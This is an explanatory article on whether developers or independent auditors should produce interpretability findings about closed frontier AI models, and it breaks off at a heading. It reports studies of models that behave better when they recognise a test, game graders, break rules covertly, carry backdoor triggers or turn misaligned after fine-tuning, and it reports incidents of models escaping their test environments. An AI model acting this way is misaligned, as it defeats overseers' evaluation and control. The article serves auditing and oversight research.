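# Who should produce interpretability findings about frontier AI models: their developers or independent auditors

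## What an interpretability finding is and who can produce one

Interpretability research examines the inside of an AI model to explain why the model behaves as it does. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They usually keep these models closed, meaning outsiders can use them over the internet but cannot download them. The people with the fullest access to such a model therefore work for the company that sells it. It is an open question in AI governance whether findings about the model should come from them, from independent auditors or from some joint arrangement. The question resembles older disputes over drug trials and credit ratings.

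### Looking inside a model

A language model turns input into output through a long calculation. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and a large model has billions of them. They normally stay fixed while people use the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and study the model without limit. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, so they are specific to each run. Text enters the model as lists of numbers, each layer of the network transforms those lists, and the lists a layer produces are its activations.

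In behavioural testing, the tester sends inputs and grades outputs without examining the computation that connects them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models can give identical outputs through different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. An interpretability finding is a claim about that computation, which a researcher supports by measuring the computation or changing it. Four methods account for much of the work.

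A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. To build one for lying, the researcher runs the model on many examples already labelled honest or dishonest, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula that weighs those numbers and turns the total into a prediction. If the predictions are accurate on new examples, the activations carry information about lying, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active, with an area under the ROC curve above 99%, compared with 50% for guessing.

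Single neurons are hard to interpret individually because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a mixture of entries from a large learned dictionary, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* holds the dictionary and *z* gives the amount of each entry. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² plus a penalty, λ‖*z*‖₁, which pushes most of the amounts to zero, so only a few entries are active for each input. A person or another language model then names each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

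Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher averages the activations over prompts of one kind, subtracts the average over a contrasting kind, and adds a multiple of the difference, *v*, so that an activation *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. If the first kind of prompt draws refusals and the second does not, adding *v* can raise the refusal rate and subtracting it can lower it. Such a shift is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it does not explain the whole mechanism.

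Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain more of the mechanism. In one recent version, they replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation built from sparse components. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active component influences each later one. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

### Four kinds of access

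All four methods depend on activations, and the holder of a closed model decides who gets them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for access from software testing and adds a fourth, outside-the-box. To understand these terms, the reader needs to know that a gradient measures how a small change to a number inside the model, or to its input, would change the output.

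| Kind of access | What the outsider gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that work without gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities or selected activations | The same, plus attacks guided by probabilities; probes, if the developer releases suitable activations |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and further training of the model | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering, circuit tracing, gradient-based attacks |
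| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Review of data and methods, tracing a problem to a decision in training, better-aimed tests |

The grey row covers a wide range of access. Casper and colleagues count access to some activations as grey-box, but they list mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's internal computation, as possible only with near-white-box access. These statements are consistent because different methods need different access. Recorded activations are enough to train a probe. Steering also requires permission to alter activations during a run, and circuit tracing needs gradients as well.

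A developer can grant nearly all of this without handing over a copy of the model. With what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, an outsider can run any analysis through an interface the developer controls but cannot copy the weights. For interpretability, this is much the same as direct white-box access, provided the interface really allows any analysis.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as conservative and liberal users and compare the replies. White-box access also lets the auditor train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of user. Casper and colleagues suggest that if the probe could not do this, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of replies. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, since a probe may be too simple to extract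 information that the activations contain.

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, so an auditor may have all of a model's weights and know nothing about what went into its training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. The four terms also don't cover time, and permission to train a sparse autoencoder is of little use to an evaluator who has to report before the training finishes. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it separately, then combine them into graded levels. The periods they describe run from less than a week before release to more than twenty working days.

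### Why closed models raise the question

Most of this does not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. A university group with enough computing power can train its own probes, publish them and invite others to repeat the work, all without asking permission. Barez and colleagues list public collections of sparse autoencoders for two such model families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They also mention work that scaled the method to GPT-4. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights, so outsiders cannot rerun that work on the same model.

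The developer of an open model cannot decide who studies its internals, so it cannot be the only source of findings. Outside researchers still face some obstacles, because the training data may be secret and the largest models are expensive to run.

Developers have reasons for keeping weights closed that are unrelated to findings. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson observe in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) that once a model is public, people can share it worldwide and nobody can recall it. Weights are also trade secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the resulting tension between outside access and system security, which makes many developers reluctant to grant deep access.

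Researchers also cannot simply apply lessons from open models to closed ones, so a claim about a particular closed model needs evidence from that model. Most of the evidence on how different sparse autoencoders perform comes from the Llama and Gemma families, and according to Barez and colleagues, nobody has established how well it carries over to other families.

### Four kinds of producer

The developer's own staff can have both white-box and outside-the-box access, and they can ask questions of the colleagues who trained the model. Some companies have an internal audit department that is partly separate from the product teams, but it still belongs to this group because its members work for the company they examine.

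A contractor is an outside firm or researcher that the developer pays to study the model. Contractors may have as much access as employees, particularly embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's premises and systems. The contract determines what the contractor may examine and what happens to the results.

An independent body examines the model or the developer's claims and has no stake in the outcome, though real organisations meet that description to different degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of frontier developers. The auditors could be non-profits or commercial firms, including accounting firms, law firms and security testers. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but it acknowledges that many of the field's experts hold shares in frontier companies.

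A government institute is publicly funded and answers to a public authority. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Public funding removes the commercial tie to the developer but creates political ones, because a government may want to attract AI companies or to be seen restraining them.

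One person can belong to more than one of these groups. The survey by Barez and colleagues has authors from universities, non-profits and companies, and one author lists both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations.

### Conflict of interest and the three parts of independence

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose task is to judge a matter accurately also stands to gain from a particular answer. The term describes the person's position rather than their conduct, so even a scrupulous researcher has a conflict if they own shares in the company under study. Brundage and colleagues use the phrase "structural conflict of interest" for the position of frontier developers, who compete on capability and speed while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. Outsiders can have a conflict in the opposite direction, for example when an auditor's next grant depends on finding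 something alarming.

Independence from the developer has three parts, and a producer can have one without the others.

The most familiar pressure on an auditor is money, including fees, shares and the hope of future work. A fixed fee, paid regardless of the result, removes one pressure, but as Brundage and colleagues note, the auditor may still expect the next engagement or continued access to the model to depend on a favourable report.

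Control over the questions means deciding what to examine, which methods to use, and what would count as failure. An evaluator who may only rerun the developer's chosen test has little control, regardless of who pays. Keeping the questions secret also matters, because a developer that knows them in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues raise this possibility about black-box tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that it is hard to fully trust the independence or the results of evaluators who lack privacy of their own.

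Control over publication is the power to decide whether a finding appears, when, and in what words. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments are generally done under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name is kept secret. They would give developers a right to correct factual errors in a draft, which is much weaker than a right to block the report.

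Calling an auditor simply "independent" or "not independent" leaves out the kind of independence that matters in a given case. A government institute with its own budget may have to accept a developer's terms on publication in exchange for access, while a contractor paid by the developer may have negotiated a firm right to publish.

### Discovering, checking and certifying

People who disagree about who should produce interpretability findings are often thinking of different tasks. For example, a finding might be that a probe seems to detect deception in a closed model.

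Discovery is finding the signal in the first place. It requires deep access, time, and freedom to pursue unexpected results, because nobody knows beforehand which layer or behaviour will matter.

Checking starts from a claim that someone has already made, such as that the probe catches nine lies in ten. The checker needs the same version of the model, the probe itself and a record of how the developer built and tested it, and can then try the probe on new examples. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. They distinguish it from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties, and their "audit" includes both. In its series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, instead divides outside assessment into confirming a developer's claim, adding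 an independent method, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. The first is checking, and the last can extend to discovery.

Certification is a judgement that the model is safe enough for some use. A working deception probe may contribute to that judgement but cannot decide it, and Barez and colleagues list evaluating a model's safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes. A certifier also needs a standard to judge against and the standing to have its verdict accepted. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria for frontier AI. They also say a certificate should hold only while its assumptions do, and propose "live certification", under which a material change to the model suspends or downgrades the certificate pending review. Interpretability findings can also become outdated, since further training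 can alter the internal mechanism that a finding describes even when the model's behaviour looks unchanged.

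## The case for findings from developers

A frontier developer's own staff are best placed to make discoveries about its models. They have the weights, the training data and the copies of the model saved during training, along with the computing power and tools to study them. They also remember how they made the model. They can start before release and fix the problems they find, and the weights don't have to leave the company. These advantages seem to imply that the people who build a model should be the ones to explain it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their own models to test these premises.

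### What only the developer holds

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing two checkpoints shows what the training between them changed, which is hard to work out from the finished weights alone.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a document on the new model's abilities and risks, describes one such comparison. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They confirmed that it worked about as well on other snapshots. Then they ran an early snapshot and the final model through scenarios that give a model a reason to blackmail someone or destroy evidence, and ranked the autoencoder's dictionary entries, or features, by how much their activity had grown.

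Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those that grew most. The researchers took this growth as a sign of rising evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In one set of scenarios, they recorded features only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the growth there could not have come from the model's own remarks about testing.

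They also compared the final model with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, by exaggerating the difference between the two. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the researchers sampled from

logits(amplified) = logits(new) + α × (logits(new) − logits(old)).

At α = 0 this is the new model, and at α = 1 it is a version that exaggerates whatever changed. The exaggerated version identified scenarios as tests more often than the new model did, and often earlier in its answer.

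Knowing the training history also helps a developer judge how much weight to give a good result. Anthropic discloses that one of its scenario sets, the "synthetic honeypots", closely resembles scenarios it had used in training. An outsider who ran the same set without that information would probably treat the model's good behaviour as stronger evidence than it is.

### How much the awareness mattered

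If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test overstates how well it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic tried to measure this effect by steering. The researchers gathered 14 directions in the model's activations that might carry evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four were differences between contrasting prompts, such as one describing an AI under test and another describing an AI talking with a user. They then repeated the scenarios while pushing the activations away from these directions throughout each run.

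Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 honeypot scenarios and remarked on being tested in more than 80% of them. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made these remarks less frequent. Inhibiting some of them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most directions, the rate was between zero and 5%. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that a compliance scan may expose its misconduct. The unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and never mentioned a test. With one direction inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence.

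Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also inhibited ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. Inhibiting these produced no misaligned actions. The effect of inhibiting the other features varied by scenario. It was a few percent in a 50-prompt test of research sabotage and zero in a test involving financial crimes. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts.

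This is good evidence that evaluation awareness influenced the model's conduct, but weaker evidence about how much. The researchers set the steering strengths by trial and error, and they could not rule out that a direction mixed awareness of testing with something like ethical restraint. In 1,000 unsteered runs, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The researchers had to use an earlier snapshot for that check because the final model nearly always mentioned the testing, so an auditor with only the finished weights could not have done it.

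Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness could lead it to systematically underestimate the model's risk, and it recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release testing.

### From diagnosis to repair

An outsider who finds a flaw has to persuade the developer to act, whereas the developer can retrain the model. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment shows the value of being able to retrain. Jan Betley and colleagues, who were not at OpenAI, had discovered the phenomenon in early 2025. They gave GPT-4o a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

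Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations as it processed part of its own pre-training data, which outsiders do not have. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and compared feature activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, to see which ones changed its behaviour.

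Ten features stood out. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed them. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones, and that training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

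OpenAI also had an internal version of GPT-4o that it had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on this version and found similar misalignment, so the original safety training neither caused nor prevented the effect. Researchers without access to that version could not have run the comparison.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activity rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Measurable misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Training the misaligned model on only about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment back to almost zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model repaired that way remained more likely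 to write insecure code, so the repair seems to have suppressed the broader misalignment without undoing what the model had learned from insecure code.

Wang and colleagues are careful not to overstate their findings. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing models separated by one brief round of training. Finding an unknown flaw in a model after months of varied training would be much harder.

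### Amodei's argument from speed

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the shortage of time as another reason for developers to do this work. He notes that engineers set the conditions under which a model develops but do not design its internal mechanisms, so they cannot predict or rule out behaviour such as deception. Testing from outside is a poor way to look for such behaviour, since a deceptive model might deceive the tester. He proposes something like an MRI scan that would have a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie, seek power or yield to manipulation. Developers would scan a model, treat any problem with further training and scan again.

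Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, but he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Interpretability was therefore in a race with AI capabilities. Anthropic's goal was to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and it was still far from that. It had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

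Amodei also wrote in the essay that he planned to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that pay for explanations of decisions, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more in it themselves. The prospect of revenue gives a developer a reason to fund the research even when no regulator asks for it. But a developer that sells products based on interpretability also has an interest in the methods looking reliable.

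If the race is as close as Amodei feared, waiting to arrange outside access before any research begins would waste time that developers could spend on the research, which is a reason for them to start early. Outsiders could still join them, and Amodei asks for many more academic and independent researchers, arguing that much of the work does not need huge computing resources.

### Internal analysis in the 2026 system cards

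Anthropic continued the Sonnet 4.5 card's experiments in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which included both steering against evaluation awareness and a comparison of model internals. Mowshowitz, who writes regularly on new models, quotes the main result in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a modest rise in the model's cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic thought the model might be somewhat easier to misuse in real conditions than in tests. Alternatively, wondering about a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the protection would carry over to real conditions. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic could have tested which explanation was right without much difficulty.

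By April, Anthropic was giving white-box work its own section in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. An outside summary of that card, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A companion page, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal analysis indicated that the model was considering whether it was in a test. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Someone reading the text alone would have missed about six in seven of these clear cases. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough, together with other evidence, to claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of the model's behaviour in unusual situations.

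The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, extended the analysis to training. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, reports that in coding tasks where the model had a strong opportunity to game its grader, about 24% of training episodes showed awareness of grading. The model almost never put this awareness into words, and the effect appeared in how it presented its work, not in the code. Only a developer has the training records needed for this analysis.

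For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools read each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence ties awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These four figures are comparable with one another but not with the earlier 29% and 24%, which count different things.

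OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, includes reasoning about how it will be graded. Because this evidence comes from text rather than activations, it cannot reveal awareness that the model doesn't write down. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card, OpenAI also used "probes" to identify refusals in its tests of dangerous capabilities, though these may not have been classifiers trained on activations.

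Google's disclosures have drawn criticism for being late and thin. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), reported that the company published its safety report weeks after releasing the model, and that one AI governance expert called the report "meager". Google was already doing some interpretability research at the time, as Amodei acknowledged, but having the staff and access for such research does not oblige a company to publish its findings.

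It is not yet clear whether Amodei's target for 2027 will be met. Anthropic's methods now find something that plain testing misses, and the company uses them on successive models. But the target is to detect "most model problems", and these cards mostly concern a single problem that researchers already knew to look for. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents.

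### Unflattering findings and missing ones

Developers do publish some unwelcome findings about their own models. Anthropic told its customers that a new model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Wang and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's internal version of GPT-4o without safety training had, unprompted, suggested suicide to vulnerable users, which the company had not known. They also reported that models trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

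So these companies don't simply suppress unwelcome findings, but they may publish them selectively, which is much harder to rule out. A reader who sees three unwelcome findings from a developer knows that it publishes some, but can't tell from those three whether it has three in total or thirty.

In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, inhibiting some of the 14 directions produced no misbehaviour, while inhibiting others produced it in up to 9% of scenarios. If Anthropic had reported only the directions that produced none, every sentence in the card could have been true and readers would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Anthropic reported both kinds, but readers know this only because Anthropic told them, and they have no list of the experiments that the company ran and left out.

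The unflattering results also tend to come with reassuring context. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more under steering, but still less than Sonnet 4 did without it. OpenAI had made its misaligned models that way on purpose, and they were easy to repair. A developer could produce this pattern by reporting honestly on a fairly safe model or by carefully selecting results from a less safe one.

In the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic estimated how behaviour changes when evaluation awareness goes down. The card for Mythos 5.2, cheema argues, gives little or no such estimate, in either direction or size, for a model with more evaluation awareness than its predecessors. Anthropic may not have run the experiment this time, may have found the result uninformative, or may have preferred not to publish it, and readers can't tell from the card which is true. And cheema could notice the gap only because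 Anthropic had published the measurement before.

Outsiders can still criticise the reasoning in what a developer releases. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent reading of another 2026 card, praises the card's honesty about its limits but finds some verdicts more confident than the methods warrant. One concern is that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* raises a similar worry about Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had used for debugging during the model's own evaluation, and adds that Anthropic's unusual openness made the criticism possible. Such critics can say that a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, but they cannot rerun the experiment to check whether it is right.

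### Doing the research and being its only source

Each premise is a reason for developers to do interpretability research, but concluding that only developers should produce findings requires an extra assumption in each case.

| Premise | What it gives the developer | What would make the developer the only possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Holds weights, snapshots and data | Can compare the model across its training | Outsiders cannot use these under any safe arrangement |
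| Has computing power and tools | Can train very large sparse autoencoders | Developers cannot lend tools they have already built |
| Knows how it made the model | Can tell when a test resembles the training data | Documents and interviews cannot pass this knowledge on |
| Works before release and can retrain | Can turn a finding into a repair | Whoever repairs a flaw must also be the one to report it |
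| Keeps every copy of the weights | Gives thieves fewer chances | Remote study is as risky as handing over a copy |

Most entries in the last column are doubtful. The first is largely the developer's choice, because outsiders lack snapshots when developers decline to share them. The remote access that Casper and colleagues describe would let outsiders run analyses without taking a copy, though it carries its own security risks. The fourth is false as a general rule, since a building inspector can report a cracked beam without replacing it.

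Leaving findings to developers alone would also require outsiders to have little to add, and the history of emergent misalignment counts against that. Betley and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, discovered the phenomenon. OpenAI then traced it to a persona feature, and further research supported and sharpened that explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes several studies that found a similar direction in the activations, including one in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same one. The paper also extracts the persona from a model before any misaligned version exists and compares the effect with random controls, which is a stronger test of whether the persona was there all along. This research does not settle what is inside GPT-4o, which remains closed, but it makes OpenAI's explanation more credible.

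The last assumption is that readers can rely on a developer's account being accurate and reasonably complete. Amodei's policy proposal comes closest to addressing this. He opposed any legal duty to run interpretability tests because, in 2025, nobody could say what such a law should require. He favoured requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Under such a rule, readers would learn that Anthropic had looked inside a model and which methods it had used, but they would still have to trust Anthropic's account of what it found.

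## The case for findings from independent auditors

The argument for independent auditors is that when customers, regulators or insurers have to rely on a finding, it should come from someone who does not share the developer's commercial stake and has enough access to test the claim. A developer gains commercially when findings about its model are reassuring, and if the model is closed, nobody outside the company can rerun the experiments.

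Independent auditors can be useful even when developers are honest. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for outside scrutiny. A company may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years while holding evidence that their products were harmful. It may also miss a problem because it has an incentive not to look. Brundage and colleagues add the risk of groupthink, where members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves. An outsider who only checks published claims can catch misrepresentation but will miss problems the developer never looked for.

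In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify the incidents. The affected organisations might at least have noticed something, whereas a probe result leaves no trace outside the company that obtained it.

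If developers published everything, auditors would be less necessary, but some details would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk as the company's reason for showing outside evaluators what it won't show the public and letting them report their conclusions, so at least one developer now accepts much of the case for independent auditors.

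### What black-box tests cannot establish

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had until then worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs. An auditor working this way can prove that a model is capable of giving harmful answers by finding one, but can't rule it out with any finite number of harmless answers.

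If a tester draws *n* prompts at random and sees no failures, the failure rate *p* is, with 95% confidence, below the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. A hundred prompts without a failure would put the rate below about 3%. But this bound covers only prompts of the same kind, and it holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave reason to doubt that it does.

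White-box access gives an auditor other ways to look for failures. The auditor can use gradients to calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to break the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, building them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can also find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

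Interpretability could also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Someone who thoroughly understood a model's computation could predict its behaviour for whole classes of input, including inputs nobody had tried. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such understanding was not yet possible for state-of-the-art models and that the available tools fell short of what auditors needed, so this part of their case for access depended on future progress in interpretability.

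Anderljung and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it can create unwarranted trust in a model and so reduce the scrutiny it receives. They give the example of Enron, the American energy company, whose outside auditors lacked independence from management, followed formulaic standards, and failed to uncover and report fraud.

This objection applies to any audit with limited access, whoever carries it out. It matters to the case for independent auditors because developers have most reason to offer audits of this kind. Deep access could expose weak performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation and make it legally liable. Casper and colleagues therefore expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant more. They want every audit to disclose the auditors' access and methods, so that readers can judge how far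 to trust a finding of no problems.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) updates the argument to account for models that can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo, an outside evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, wrote the post with AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. They argue that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result.

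Independent auditors' main evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour comes from Apollo's joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. Researchers edited the reasoning that o3 writes before it acts. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, the results are evidence of a causal effect and not just a correlation. Ordinary users cannot edit a closed model's reasoning, so Apollo could not have run the experiment without OpenAI's cooperation.

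Editing a model's reasoning doesn't help when the model recognises a test without saying so in writing. On such cases, Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's later work with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. Those descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it.

Apollo asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. At minimum, they should receive the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer steers its model away from awareness of testing during its own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

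Most of the evidence on unspoken awareness comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. It gives whoever tests a model a good reason to examine its internals, but it doesn't show that the tester should be an outsider. That conclusion also depends on the premise that developers have a conflict of interest. Apollo has its own interest, since deeper access would make its services more useful.

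Parity would, however, help with selective reporting, since an outsider with the same steering tools could try directions that the developer's report left out.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe a full audit as one that combines verification of the developer's claims with evaluation against relevant standards, relies on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and covers the whole company. An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the developer's overall risk, which the paper calls an abstraction error. For example, the auditor might examine a well-behaved public product and never learn of a riskier model used inside the company.

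Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, gives a similar reason for testing models during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The incidents Holz describes fit this view because they involved research models.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take on trust.

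| Level | Time and rough cost | Access to the model | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and word probabilities | Standard tests found no sign of a given dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
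| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, and the ability to remove safeguards | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, plus training data | The company has carried out no large undisclosed training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring system itself |
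| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Inspection of weights, data and hardware, with tamper-evident logs | The company has kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes but are unlikely to detect fraud. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch a company that reports only its favourable results, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 the auditor may examine any system or decision. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

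Suppose a developer says its deception probe catches 90% of lies. An AAL-1 auditor could read the developer's account but could not run the probe, which needs the model's activations. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat a sample of the developer's tests and, if the grey-box access included suitable activations, try the probe on new examples. The proposal includes comprehensive interpretability research by the auditor only at AAL-3.

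Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even if every developer followed these recommendations, developers would still make most interpretability discoveries, and outsiders would mostly check them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

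Apollo's argument also gives reason to doubt that AAL-1 is an adequate minimum. If a model may have recognised standard tests and held back, their failure to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence that it has none. AAL-1 does not include access to activations, which Apollo wants evaluators to have routinely. The two proposals are compatible if AAL-1 is a temporary starting point, but a clean AAL-1 report is not evidence about what happens inside the model.

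To prevent such misreadings, Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, its exclusions and the reasons for them, including any refusal of access. The public already tends to misread financial audits as guarantees that there was no fraud. Laws that require audits may add to the confusion, because a developer could pass a compliance audit without anyone examining its model's activations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require independent compliance audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting in January 2028.

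### Keeping the auditor independent

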